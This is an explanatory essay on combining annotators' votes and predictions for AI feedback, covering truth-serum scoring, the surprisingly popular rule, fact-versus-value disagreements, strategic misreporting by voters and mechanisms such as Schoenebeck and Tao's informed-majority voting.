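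Weaver and Prelec ran the best test of scoring without a promise that honesty pays. They told 27 people only that their earnings would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants, then showed them the payment after each item. These people claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, and in the last quarter they did so at a significantly lower rate than the control group in the earlier experiment. Payments can therefore change behaviour without any appeal to honesty. But the participants may have learned only that they lose money by claiming to know unfamiliar names, and avoiding such claims happens to be honest on a recognition test. Someone deciding whether to admit an unpopular opinion has no equally simple rule to learn.

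This distinction matters more for annotators than for people who take a single survey. Annotators who rate responses for months will see which answers earn more, and if their earnings seem to contradict the promise that honesty pays, that promise will stop working.

Weaver and Prelec suggest that anonymity may work better than payment for stigmatised behaviour. They cite a survey of adolescents in which reports of some stigmatised behaviours, including injecting drugs, tripled when a computer read the questions aloud through headphones, compared with an ordinary anonymous questionnaire. The truth serum makes anonymity harder to provide because each person's bonus depends on their answers.

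## What does a surprisingly popular answer mean when the question is about values?

Even if everyone answers honestly, the analyst still has to interpret the result. On a question of fact, the surprisingly popular answer is, according to the theory, the one the evidence supports. On a question of values, the same calculation also selects an answer, but that answer may only be a view that is more common than people thought.

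### The same replies with two explanations

The earlier example had two equally likely worlds, with signal a reaching 90% of people in world A and 60% in world B. Now suppose a and b are values instead of evidence. Annotators choose between a blunt reply (A) and a gentle reply (B) to a student who has failed an exam. People with value a prefer bluntness, and people with value b prefer gentleness. The annotators don't know whether 90% or 60% of their society prefers bluntness, and before considering their own preference they think the two equally likely.

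Each person again treats their own answer as a sample of one, so the arithmetic is the same. If the true figure is 60%, the analyst receives the replies below.

| | a and b are evidence | a and b are values |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A | 60% | 60% |
| Prediction for A by people who chose A | 78% | 78% |
| Prediction for A by people who chose B | 66% | 66% |
| Average prediction for A | 73.2% | 73.2% |
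| Answer the rule selects | B | B |
| What this means | B is true | More people prefer B than the group expected |

Any formula that uses only votes and predictions must give the same result for both columns, because its inputs are the same. This holds for any number of answers. Any factual question that fits the model can be turned into a value question by treating each signal as a taste and each possible world as a possible society, while keeping the prior, the signal frequencies and the vote that goes with each signal. Everyone's predictions stay the same, because they depend only on the three things that were kept. The only difference is that the value question doesn't assume that one of the answers is true.

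A larger sample doesn't help. A test that correctly labels the first column "factual" 80% of the time will also wrongly label the second column "factual" 80% of the time. The two error rates always add up to 100%, as they would with random guessing.

This argument is derived from the model of Prelec and colleagues, but they do not state it as a theorem. Prelec's 2019 slides, *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, come close to it. If everyone is honest, a person's score under the truth serum equals the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual distribution of opinions, plus a constant. Only a corollary links the scores to truth. If the distribution of opinions contains enough information to establish a single objectively true answer, the scores also rank people by the probability they gave to that answer.

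In the example, people with b gave the actual distribution a probability of 80% and people with a gave it 40%, so people with b score higher by ln 2, or 0.69. They knew more about the subject of the question if b is evidence, but if b is a liking for gentle replies, they only had a better idea of how many people share it.

Prelec separates questions whose true answer depends on the person, such as how someone would vote in a referendum, from questions with one answer for everybody, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. An analyst can often tell which kind a question is by reading it. But "Is this reply acceptable?" could be either kind, and the analyst can't tell which from the votes and predictions.

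Austen-Smith and Banks made the missing assumption explicit in their voting model. As McCoy and Prelec describe it, every voter wants the option that matches the true state of the world. McCoy and Prelec's own model leaves out what voters want. The ranking methods of Hosseini and colleagues assume that there is a true ranking and that each voter sees a noisy version of it. If a developer used these methods to rank writing styles, they would treat every difference in taste as an error about the true ranking.

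The derivation shows that a factual dispute and a value dispute can produce identical replies, but it doesn't show that they usually do. If factual disputes tended to produce larger surprises, an analyst who had sorted many past questions by type could guess the type of a new one better than chance. But that guess would depend on what the analyst knew about the past questions.

### Who would wear a "Repent" sign?

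The "Repent" experiment shows how the rule applies to a question without a correct answer. The predictions that McCoy and Prelec quote, 61% and 30%, are averages over two signs, "Repent" and "Eat at Joe's". Ross, Greene and House (1977) give the results for each sign in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. They asked some Stanford students to imagine being asked to wear a sign, and asked others to actually wear one. They also gave stories to groups of 80 students, one story per group, and asked the students what they would do, for example whether they would let a supermarket use a film of them praising it in a television commercial.

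The last column below combines the predictions of the two sides according to their size.

| Choice | Actual share | Predicted by those who chose it | Predicted by the others | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wear the "Repent" sign (imagined) | 51% | 58% | 30% | 44% |
| Wear the "Repent" sign (real request) | 50% | 64% | 23% | 43% |
| Refuse to appear in the commercial | 34% | 43% | 24% | 31% |
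| Contest a speeding ticket | 54% | 48% | 28% | 39% |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80% | 67% | 46% | 63% |

All five choices are surprisingly popular, but none is correct in the way that "no" is correct about Philadelphia, because students who refuse to wear a sign for half an hour are not mistaken about anything.

The commercial is the most worrying case for anyone looking for an informed minority, because the rule selects an option that only a third of the students chose. Those who refused expected to be outnumbered, and the others underestimated how many they were. People who know about Harrisburg show the same pattern. The likelier explanation here is that some students dislike the idea of being on television. (The margin is thin. If four of the 27 who refused had agreed instead, and each side's average prediction had stayed the same, the rule would have selected signing.)

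### How people misjudge each other

The false consensus effect described earlier can be reasonable, but people seem to overdo it. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, had 122 students agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality test and then estimate what percentage of people would agree with each. Compared with the true percentages, the students' estimates tended to be higher for statements they agreed with. Neither warning them about the bias nor showing them the true percentage after every estimate removed it.

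This extra projection can make a minority's answer surprisingly popular even when nobody has any private information. Suppose everyone has seen a poll showing that 80% of people prefer short answers and 20% prefer long ones. Ideal respondents would all predict 80% for short answers, so neither answer would be surprisingly popular. But if each person adds ten points to their own side, the majority predicts 90% for short answers and the minority predicts 70%. The average prediction for short answers is then 86%, which leaves 14% for long answers. Long answers actually get 20% of the vote, so the rule selects them.

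The bias favours the minority in this example because more people exaggerate in the majority's favour. To cancel it out, each person in the minority would have to exaggerate four times as much. Minorities do sometimes exaggerate heavily. When Ross and colleagues asked 40 students to wear the "Eat at Joe's" sign, the 12 who refused estimated on average that 57% would refuse, which helped make "wear it" the surprisingly popular answer.

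*Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found a larger false consensus effect on questions that are more open to interpretation. Words such as "helpful" and "harmful" are very open to interpretation, so the problem could be worse in AI feedback than on questions about capitals.

Pluralistic ignorance means that people misjudge what others privately think, and a whole group can do it in the same direction. Ross and colleagues point out that it can occur together with false consensus, as it did with the speeding ticket. Most students would have contested the ticket, but those students estimated that only 48% would do so, and the students who would have paid estimated 28%. Both groups guessed too low, which is pluralistic ignorance, but those who would have contested it gave the higher estimate, which is false consensus.

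An opinion can therefore be surprisingly popular because the people who hold it rarely express it, whether or not they have good grounds for it. Conversely, if 10% of people hold a view but argue for it so often that everyone expects 25% to hold it, the rule will reject it, even if it is right.

The blog post *Pluralistic Ignorance and Bayesian Truth Serum* (2010) describes why predictions alone aren't enough to show what a group thinks. If people bet on the group's opinion and all of them misjudge it, the best strategy is to bet on the mistaken impression, and the market repeats the mistake. Asking people for their own views as well reveals the gap between what the group thinks and what its members believe it thinks.

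### Finding hidden support

That gap is useful information about values. In the exam example, 40% of people prefer gentle replies, while the group expected about 27%. A developer who had assumed that few users wanted gentle replies would learn that many do, and might offer a choice of tone. But 60% still prefer blunt ones. If the developer can offer only one tone and wants to please as many people as possible, the gap is no reason to choose the gentle one.

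Publishing the true percentage would remove the surprise without changing anybody's preference. But on the factual version of the question, ideal respondents who learned that only 60% had voted for A would realise that they were in world B, and those who had voted for A would change their minds.

Truth-serum scores may also help find careless answers to questions about preferences. Prelec's slides describe an unpublished study in which several thousand Americans gave the probability that they would vote for each party and later reported what they had done. The stated probabilities of the lowest-scoring fifth matched their later behaviour poorly. Prelec suggests giving high scorers more weight to offset people who answer without consulting their own opinion, but warns that too much extra weight overshoots the true figure. In the exam example, where everyone is sincere, any extra weight for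 high scorers would exaggerate support for gentle replies.

### If moral questions have correct answers

A moral realist, who believes there are objective moral facts, can object that the value version of the example leaves out too much. If cruelty to animals is objectively wrong, some people may have noticed something about it that others missed, and they could be an informed minority in the full sense.

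This objection affects the definition of a value disagreement as one that would remain if everyone knew all the relevant facts. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist among people who are rational, open to new evidence and fully informed of the relevant *non-moral* facts. A realist can accept that such disagreements exist and still say that one side is wrong. Others argue that fundamental disagreements would show realism to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes that philosophers have also used moral disagreement to support realism, so the existence of a dispute does not settle whether realism is true.

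The surprisingly popular rule needs more than realism. Among other things, the particular question must have an objective answer. Enoch points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism* that realism is only the claim that some moral truths are objective. A realist about cruelty can therefore believe there is no fact about how bluntly a chatbot should speak to a student.

The rule also requires a view to be more common if it is true than if it is false. This is plausible for state capitals, because if Philadelphia were the capital, teachers would teach that and maps would show it. It is much less obvious for morality, and how much evidence a view's popularity provides depends on how strongly popularity is linked to truth. Suppose that two rival moral views, a and b, are equally likely to be correct, and that the analyst has learned that 60% of people hold a.

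| Chance of the 60% society if b is correct | Chance of the 60% society if a is correct | Probability that b is correct, given the 60% society |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first row is the original factual example. In the last row, upbringing or custom determines how common each view is, regardless of whether the view is true. The votes and predictions are the same in all three rows, so they can't show how much moral evidence a surprisingly popular answer provides. A moral realist who wants to use the rule needs some other argument that a view's truth affects how common it is. Respondents would also need some idea of how many people would hold each view if it were false, which is harder to imagine for a claim about cruelty than for one about Philadelphia.

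A survey of philosophers provides real votes and predictions on questions close to these. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 931 philosophers at 99 leading departments, and 216 members of the same target group predicted the results. They expected their colleagues to favour subjective over objective aesthetic value by 68 to 32, but the objective view led by 54 to 45. They also expected consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, to lead deontology, which judges them by duties and rules, but deontology was ahead. They predicted a fairly even split on moral realism, but opinion was not evenly divided.

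Some readers have taken these surprises as evidence about philosophy. Prelec's slides put the odds that objectivists are right, rather than subjectivists, at 2.56. The figures for aesthetic value give almost the same number, since objectivism got 1.69 times its predicted share (54/32) and subjectivism got 0.66 times (45/68), a ratio of about 2.55. *Majoritarian Philosophy*, a blog post, lists surprising popularity as one of four indicators of philosophical truth. Its author leans towards moral anti-realism but finds that all four indicators point to realism, and concludes that "I should seriously consider changing my mind."

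The question of whether value is objective may well have a correct answer, even if particular questions of taste do not. But Bourget and Chalmers treated the predictions as beliefs about the profession, and found that the average prediction was off by 20 percentage points or more on many questions. Philosophers may just be wrong about what their colleagues believe. The post also reports that specialists favoured the subjective view of aesthetic value. If objectivists had evidence that others lacked, specialists would probably be more likely than others to know about it.

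Nobody can test the rule's accuracy on moral questions as researchers did on capitals, because there is no agreed set of correct answers. The same difficulty arises in identifying moral experts. Cholbi argues that what makes someone a moral expert depends on moral theory, so people with different theories will pick different experts. The Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?* summarises a sceptical argument by the philosopher Sarah McGrath. She argues that we should give the opinions of equally well-placed people the same weight as our own and that, since we have no independent way to identify moral experts, we should regard everyone as equally well placed on moral matters.

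Ben Sherman disagrees, arguing in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that people who favour marriage equality and gender equality are now in a position to reject McGrath's view on those issues. If that is right, a moral minority could sometimes show that it is better placed than its opponents to judge the issue. But it would have to show this through its reasons rather than through the surprising popularity of its answer, because an equally unpopular prejudice could produce the same votes and predictions.

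Even a reliable list of moral experts might not be enough. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes John, who comes to believe that eating meat is permissible solely because Stephanie, whom he considers a moral expert, says so. This seems suspect in a way that relying on experts about other matters does not, and McGrath presents the difference as a puzzle for realists. A company that changed its chatbot's position on eating meat because an answer was surprisingly popular would be in a weaker position than John, because it would be deferring to people it had no independent reason to regard as experts, without having heard their reasons.

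### Artistic merit and legal disputes

Another reply is that the method's inventors, Prelec and colleagues, meant it for questions like these. They do recommend it for panel decisions about artistic merit and for legal disputes, and they count its ability to handle unverifiable claims as an advantage over prediction markets. But an unverifiable claim can still be true or false. We may never know whether a different policy would have prevented a recession, although one answer is presumably right.

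Their art experiment tested judgments of market price, which the researchers could verify. Someone can know that a painting is expensive and still dislike it. Respondents also gave each work a thumbs up or thumbs down and predicted how many others would give it a thumbs up, but the paper does not use these answers. It is hard to see what the researchers could have checked them against.

In *Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) explains when a question of taste can be treated as a question of fact. If people have no common standard, their views on whether Picasso is better than Van Gogh don't reflect any truth. But if nearly everyone thought bluer paintings were better, the question would become which artist used more blue, and some people would know more about that than others. Armstrong thinks most moral questions work this way in practice, so "Is killing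 wrong?" becomes a question about what widely shared moral criteria imply.

Armstrong adds that on a purely subjective question, nobody has any relevant information to learn from. This is true of the question of which painter is better, but people can still infer from their own taste how common it is, so the rule will produce a winner.

The recommendation for art and law therefore assumes that the panel shares a standard and that its members differ in how well they apply it. Judges who accept the same statutes and precedents may come close to meeting this assumption, as may annotators who accept and apply a detailed rubric. If one member of an art jury values originality and another values technique, they disagree about the standard. A surprisingly popular verdict would then show that the jury had misjudged how many of its members cared about originality.

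### Values that depend on beliefs about facts

Many apparent disagreements about values depend on beliefs about facts. In the story about the speeding ticket, the driver was speeding, but the ticket gave the wrong time, place and weather. Some students may have wanted to contest it because they believed a court would dismiss a ticket with errors. Others may have wanted to pay because they thought a guilty driver should. The surprisingly large number who would contest the ticket could reflect legal knowledge, a different sense of fairness or both.

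The rule helps only if the surprise comes from the factual part of the disagreement and the people with unusual beliefs are right. Suppose 40% of annotators reject a piece of advice when the group expected 27%. These votes and predictions would fit any of the following cases.

| Why 40% reject the advice | Share who would reject it if everyone knew the facts |
|---|---|
| All of them object on principle | 40% |
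| 25% object on principle, and 15% know of a real danger that everyone would care about | 100% |
| 25% object on principle, and 15% believe a false rumour of danger | 25% |

The rule selects "reject" every time, but rejection is the informed majority decision only in the second case.

Better information can shrink a value disagreement, but a developer can't assume that it will remove one, because not all moral disputes are like the second case, where people share the same values and differ only in what they know. Some realists say something similar to the second case to explain why moral disagreement doesn't threaten their view. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* criticises one version of this defence on the grounds that it requires people to converge on moral values, which they don't do.

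## Can one mechanism collect both what people know and what they want?

The methods described so far assume that respondents don't care which answer the analyst selects. Few people have a stake in which city is a state capital. But if a developer uses the replies to decide how a chatbot behaves, people affected by the decision have a reason to distort their answers. A mechanism is a set of questions with a rule for turning the replies into a decision, and economists have looked for mechanisms that still work when people want different outcomes.

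### How a minority can win by lying

Suppose annotators choose between policies a and b for a chatbot, and the developer will adopt the surprisingly popular one, meaning the one that gets a larger share of the votes than annotators predicted on average. 80% want a, vote for it and predict that b will get 22% of the votes. The other 20% want b and vote for it. If these b voters honestly predict 34% for b, the average prediction is 0.8 × 22% + 0.2 × 34% = 24.4%. Policy b gets only 20%, so it loses. If the b voters all predict 0% instead, the average falls to 17.6% and b wins, although nobody has changed their vote.

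They don't have to predict zero, because any prediction below 12% is enough. Paying for accuracy would hardly deter them. Under the truth serum, with a weight of 1 on predictions, someone who believes 34% and reports 11% expects to lose 0.19 points, or 28 cents at the earlier rate of $1.50 a point.

The majority can retaliate by predicting that everyone will vote for b. If both sides always make the most extreme prediction, the average prediction for b equals the share of people who oppose it, so b wins only if its supporters outnumber its opponents. The surprisingly popular rule then becomes an ordinary majority vote and can no longer identify an informed minority.

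A simple repair is to replace the average prediction with the median. In the example, the median is 22% whatever the minority reports, so b loses. The change does no harm when everyone is honest because, in the theory, every uncertain respondent underestimates support for the correct answer, so the median is too low as well.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) makes the same point about numerical ratings. In its example, an evaluator who thinks the ideal rating is 3 exaggerates and pulls the average down from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. According to the paper, every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards manipulation. Manipulation may be harder when voters know little about each other's preferences, but a developer can't count on that.

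### Separating fixed views from views that depend on the facts

Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, built the median into a voting method for people who differ in both knowledge and preferences. The method is meant to select the informed majority decision, which is the option that more than half of the voters would prefer if they knew the relevant facts. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025) lists "majority wish" and "full information equivalence" as other names for it. This decision can differ from the option that the facts seem to favour. If most voters want a chatbot to refuse medical questions however good its answers are, refusal is the informed majority decision even if the answers are excellent.

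Their example is a university department voting on whether to hire a candidate, who is either strong or weak. Everyone has read the same CV, which gives them a common prior, and each member then interviews the candidate and forms a good or bad impression. Some members want to hire the candidate regardless of strength, perhaps because they work in the same field, and others are against it regardless. The rest want to hire only a strong candidate.

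Each member chooses one of four statements:

- (a) I definitely want to hire this person, whatever my colleagues say.
- (b) I definitely want to reject this person, whatever my colleagues say.
- (c) The interview made me more inclined to hire.
- (d) The interview made me more inclined to reject.

Members who choose (c) or (d) also predict what percentage of the department will choose (a) or (c). Members choose (c) to report which way their evidence points, not to vote for hiring. Someone whose estimate of the chance that the candidate is strong rose from 10% before the interview to 30% afterwards should choose (c), even if they would still vote against hiring.

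The organiser then does the following:

1. If more than half of the members chose (a), hire. If more than half chose (b), reject.
2. Otherwise, add up the shares that chose (a) and (c).
3. Enter a prediction of 0% for everyone who chose (a) and 100% for everyone who chose (b), and find the median of all the predictions.
4. Hire if the total from step 2 is above the median, and reject if it is not.

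In step 3, the organiser makes the most extreme prediction on behalf of people with fixed views, so they gain nothing by making up a prediction. Schoenebeck and Tao describe a simpler version in which everyone makes a prediction. It has nearly the same guarantees, but people with fixed views would do best by predicting 0% or 100%, whatever they believed. Voters may find the simpler version easier to accept, since the organiser doesn't replace anybody's prediction.

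### A department with 30% for, 30% against and 40% undecided

Suppose 30% of interviewers always want to hire, 30% never do, and 40% want to hire only a strong candidate. The evidence works as in the earlier example with two equally likely worlds. A strong candidate makes a good impression on 90% of interviewers and a weak one on 60%. Interviewers with a good impression expect 78% of interviewers to share it, and those with a bad impression expect 66% to have a good one. Including the 30% who always want to hire, interviewers with a good impression predict a combined share for (a) and (c) of 30% + 0.4 × 78% = 61.2%, and those with a bad impression predict 30% + 0.4 × 66% = 56.4%.

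| | Strong candidate | Weak candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Chose (a) | 30% | 30% |
| Chose (c) | 36% | 24% |
| Total for (a) and (c) | 66% | 54% |
| Median prediction | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Decision | Hire | Reject |
| Share who would want to hire if they knew the truth | 70% | 30% |

The method makes the right decision for the informed majority in both cases. In an ordinary vote, if members with a good impression voted to hire, the weak candidate would win with 54% of the votes. The method also has to use the median rather than the average. With the same entries of 0% and 100%, the average prediction for the weak candidate would be 53.7%, and the department would hire.

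Schoenebeck and Tao prove that in a large group, no coalition of any size can gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Members who want to hire only a strong candidate already get the decision they would make if they were fully informed. Those who always want to hire can't do better by lying, because the organiser already counts their replies towards hiring and sets their predictions to zero. Those who always want to reject can't do better either. These last two groups can't gain by colluding, because any change that benefits one hurts the other.

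The probability of a wrong decision falls exponentially as the group grows. In the example, with 100 members, the method would be wrong less than 2% of the time for either kind of candidate.

In theory, an ordinary vote could do as well if members voted strategically. Suppose 70% of the undecided members with a good impression voted to hire and all the other undecided members voted to reject. A strong candidate would then get 55% of the votes and a weak one 47%. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023) shows that, when undecided voters all want the same thing, any voting pattern that no coalition wants to change produces the informed majority decision. But members would have to work out the right percentage and trust each other to follow it. Schoenebeck and Tao think such calculations are too demanding for most voters.

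### Why voters must know how many people hold fixed views

The method also requires everyone to know how many members hold each kind of view. This is reasonable in a university department, because the members know who works in which field. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that without this knowledge, no method that ignores who sent which reply can always find the informed majority decision while ensuring that no coalition can gain by lying.

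The proof uses two departments that can look alike. In the first, a third of the members always want to hire, and the rest want to hire only if the candidate is strong. In the second, everyone wants to hire only if the candidate is strong. Nobody knows which department they are in. A strong candidate makes a good impression on one interviewer in six, and a weak candidate on none.

Suppose a weak candidate applies to the first department. The members who always want to hire pretend to be undecided, and half of them claim to have had a good impression. The organiser sees a department without fixed views in which about one member in six had a good impression. The second department would look almost the same with a strong candidate. A method that reliably hires the strong candidate in the second department will therefore usually hire the weak one in the first, against the wishes of two-thirds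 of its members.

If everyone had known about the fixed third, the lie would have backfired. Honest members would have predicted at least 33% for (a) and (c) together, and the actual total would have been only 17%.

Annotators seldom know how many others hold fixed views about a chatbot's behaviour. A developer could tell them the results of an earlier survey, but people who guessed that survey's purpose would have the same reason to hide their fixed views.

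### When people want opposite things from the same facts

The undecided members of the department all want a strong colleague. Deng, Tao and Wang (2024) study a harder case in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*. Everyone's view still depends on the facts, but two groups react to them in opposite ways. For example, a community votes on a housing tax that will either raise or lower rents. Landlords want the tax if it raises rents, and tenants want it if it lowers them. Each resident has some private evidence about the effect. Sharing this evidence would not make the two groups agree on the tax, and the smaller group has a reason to hide what it knows.

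Conflicts like this can arise over a chatbot's answers. If an explanation of a tax makes readers more likely to support the tax, its supporters will want the chatbot to give that explanation and its opponents will not.

Suppose landlords are in the majority, and 75% of residents see signs of a rise in rents if the tax would raise them, but only 50% do if it would lower them. In an ordinary vote, the landlords' safest plan is for 80% of those who see signs of a rise to vote for the tax and for all other landlords to vote against it. Whatever the tax would do, 60% of landlords then vote for the option that suits landlords. To be sure of winning even if all the tenants vote against them, these 60% must cast more than half of all votes, so landlords must make up more than 0.5/0.6 = 83.3% of the community.

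In general, the majority group's share must exceed

1 / (2M), where M = p / (p + q).

p is the share of people who see the more common of the two signs, averaged across the two cases, when that sign is right, and q is the share who see it when it is wrong. M is the largest share of the majority group that can vote for its preferred option in both cases. Below this threshold, voting never stabilizes. For example, if all the tenants vote for the tax, landlords do better by voting against it more often, and then the tenants do better by switching sides.

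Deng and colleagues also designed a method that works with a smaller majority. Residents report which group they belong to and which sign they saw. The organiser works out from the reported signs what the tax would do, then chooses the option that the larger group wants in that case. The majority's share must now exceed

1 / (1 + Δ), where Δ = p − q.

If landlords make up a share α of the community and report honestly, the share of residents reporting a given sign differs between the two cases by αΔ. Tenants can shift that share by up to 1 − α by all reporting the same sign. The landlords' evidence remains visible only if αΔ > 1 − α, or equivalently α > 1/(1 + Δ).

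In the example, Δ is 25 percentage points and the threshold is 80%. If landlords make up exactly 80% of the community, tenants can make the two cases look identical. If rents would rise, landlords who see signs of a fall make up 20% of the community, and the tenants can raise the share reporting such signs to 40% by claiming to have seen them too. If rents would fall, landlords who see such signs make up 40% of the community, and the tenants can keep the reported share at 40% by denying seeing any.

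| See signs of a rise if rents would rise | See signs of a rise if rents would fall | Majority needed, ordinary vote | Majority needed, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 60% | 83.3% | 76.9% |
| 70% | 20% | 68.8% | 66.7% |
| 95% | 5% | 52.6% | 52.6% |

When the groups are nearly equal in size, the minority's replies can outweigh the majority's evidence unless that evidence is extremely reliable. Deng and colleagues prove that at or below the second threshold, no method that ignores who sent which reply can guarantee the informed majority decision in a stable way, however good its questionnaire is. Their proof assumes that both signs are equally reliable and that people in the same group follow the same strategy.

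The new method requires more from respondents than the department's questionnaire. The organiser needs a cutoff for the share of reported signs, 40% in the example, and each resident has to estimate it. The cutoff depends on how common each sign would be in each case, which most people would struggle to say. Deng and colleagues suggest calculating the cutoff from people's forecasts of the tax's effect and of what others saw.

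Most medical advice is closer to the department example than to the landlord and tenant example, since hardly anyone wants a chatbot to give dangerous advice. A contested political question may involve both kinds of conflict at once. Deng and colleagues leave open what happens when a group contains people who are always in favor, people who are always opposed, and two subgroups that react to the facts in opposite ways.

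### If only some people can coordinate

The thresholds above protect against a minority whose members all act together. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*, worked out how large a coalition an ordinary majority vote can withstand when the majority is below the threshold. In their example, legislators vote on an economic policy that may raise or lower inflation. The majority, the Doves, want higher inflation to stimulate the economy, and the minority, the Hawks, want lower inflation. If the policy would raise inflation, 70% of legislators see signs of higher inflation, and if it would not, 20% see them.

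With more than 68.75% Doves, the vote is safe from a coalition of any size. With between 62.5% and 68.75% Doves, a stable outcome in their favour exists as long as no coalition contains 31.25% or more of the legislators. This limit falls towards Δ/4, or 12.5% of all legislators, as the Doves' share approaches half.

This is reassuring for ratings by contractors who work separately and don't know each other, but less so for a public consultation that campaign groups can flood with replies. Han and colleagues also prove only that a stable outcome exists. The Doves must still adjust their votes to the reliability of their evidence, much as the landlords did, and the proof doesn't explain how they would find the right adjustment. It also doesn't cover people who all exaggerate in the same direction out of habit rather than by plan.

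### Paying people to become informed

Voters may have no evidence to share, because learning about a policy takes effort and a single vote rarely changes the result. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) proposes a remedy called majority rule with betting. The organiser picks a random committee from the population. Each member predicts how the others will vote, then votes, and receives a large bonus if the prediction is accurate. The majority decides the outcome, except for a small chance that one randomly chosen member's vote decides it instead. The predictions don't affect which option wins, and are used only to give members a reason to learn before they vote.

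Paying people for learning about others can also lead them to learn what is good for themselves. Suppose a policy will be either good for most members or bad for most, and nobody knows which. A member who studies how it would affect them also gets a clue to how it would affect the others, and so to how informed members will vote. If the effects on different people are unrelated, studying doesn't help predict the votes, but people's mistakes about their own interests are then unrelated too and tend to cancel out in a large committee.

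Camara and colleagues prove that there is always an equilibrium in which a large committee chooses the option with the greater total benefit. In every other equilibrium, the committee does at least as well as someone choosing with only the information available beforehand. These weaker equilibria can be a problem because everyone may stay ignorant. If nobody else studies the policy, studying it doesn't help a member predict the others' votes.

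The proof assumes that the organiser can recruit as many people and pay as much as necessary, and that each person can find out what is good for them at some finite cost. The simple voting version also assumes that everyone has an equal stake. Camara and colleagues leave experiments to future work, so the closest evidence is the betting-market experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee described earlier.

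The paper also describes a version of the method for market research, which can estimate the average value that people would place on an unfamiliar product, with guarantees like those for voting. But it shows that no method can offer the same guarantees for figures that depend on how people's values are spread, such as the share who would buy the product at a given price. A developer who wants to know about minority values needs information about that spread, because the average can be the same whether a population is split between enthusiasts and opponents or everybody is indifferent.

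### Forecasting first and voting afterwards

*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) collects knowledge and preferences in separate stages. Participants first forecast how each option would affect people outside the group, for example through pollution. They then buy votes for the options they prefer, at a price that rises with the square of the number bought. The organiser adds simulated voters to represent the forecast effects on outsiders, and pays the forecasters once the real effect of the chosen option is known.

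People might distort their forecasts to help the option they want, or vote for an option because they expect their forecast about it to pay well. The organiser makes inaccurate forecasts expensive to deter distortion, and scales the payments so that a forecaster's expected reward doesn't depend on which option wins. Monroe and Waggoner prove that, with two options, the result approaches the best achievable total benefit as the amount at stake becomes large compared with any one person's interest.

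The method aims to maximize total benefit rather than reach the decision an informed majority would make, so a minority with a lot to lose can prevail. If 60% of people would each gain $1 from a policy and 40% would each lose $3, an informed majority would adopt it, but the total benefit is higher without it. But the method measures benefit by what people will pay, which favours those with more money.

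It also requires an outcome, or a good substitute for one, that the organiser can observe later. A developer could wait to see whether patients came to harm after following a chatbot's advice. But a question like that has a correct answer, even if the developer has to wait to learn it.

### What the questionnaire takes on trust

None of these methods detects whether a disagreement is about facts or values. In the hiring example, the members report this themselves by choosing between a fixed view and one that depends on the interview. The predictions then help the organiser work out whether the candidate is strong, but the organiser has to accept the members' account of their own reasons.

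People can be wrong about those reasons. Someone may say that a chatbot should never answer medical questions, whatever others have found, but hold that view only because they believe the chatbot invents half of its answers. They would choose (b), and the organiser would count a mistaken belief as a fixed preference.

Whether a view counts as fixed also depends on which facts are in doubt. In the medicine example at the start, annotator C tolerates a 20% chance of harm and annotator A only 5%. If the chance is either 2% or 10%, C always accepts the advice and seems to have a fixed view, while A's answer depends on the facts. If the chance could be 30%, C's answer depends on them too. Schoenebeck and Tao extend their method to facts that vary along a scale and let each voter have a different threshold, but the organiser must still choose a scale that covers the facts people care about.

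Their method handles only two options, and as of 2021 they had not tested it on real voters. They suggest letting groups use it to choose a film and then asking people whether they enjoyed the film. A developer who tried the method would learn how many people say that no evidence would change their minds, which an ordinary vote doesn't show. That figure could be worth having even if the developer made the final decision another way.

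The informed majority decision also does not protect a minority. Schoenebeck and Tao acknowledge that the majority can impose its will, as in any majority vote. In the college-admissions example from the first section, if the well-off students vote based on their own needs, the informed majority decision is still to leave out information about Pell Grants.

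## Do patterns across many ratings separate mistakes from values?

The hiring questionnaire works only if people describe their own reasons correctly. A developer who doesn't want to rely on that can instead look at how the same annotators rate many items. Votes and predictions on a single question fit a factual dispute and a value dispute equally well, but ratings of hundreds of items provide more evidence. Someone who knows a subject tends to be right about it consistently, while someone who isn't paying attention disagrees with others at random. People who share a value tend to disagree with others about the same kinds of items, and in the same direction.

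Statisticians, anthropologists and social media engineers have built methods that use these patterns. Each method needs several people to rate the same items, so none is much use on data like InstructGPT's, where most comparisons have only one label.

### Estimating each person's error rate

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a model in which every item has one true answer and every rater has their own error rates. Let Tₐ(i, j) be the probability that rater a answers j when the truth is i, and let νᵢ be the share of items whose true answer is i. If raters make their errors independently, Bayes' rule gives

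P(truth is i) ∝ νᵢ × Πₐ Tₐ(i, a's answer).

The computer knows neither the true answers nor the error rates, so it estimates them in turn:

1. Use the vote shares on each item as first guesses at the probability of each answer.
2. Estimate νᵢ and each person's error rates from those probabilities. Tₐ(i, j) is the total probability of i over the items where a answered j, divided by the total probability of i over all the items a rated.
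3. Put the new estimates into the formula above to get better probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

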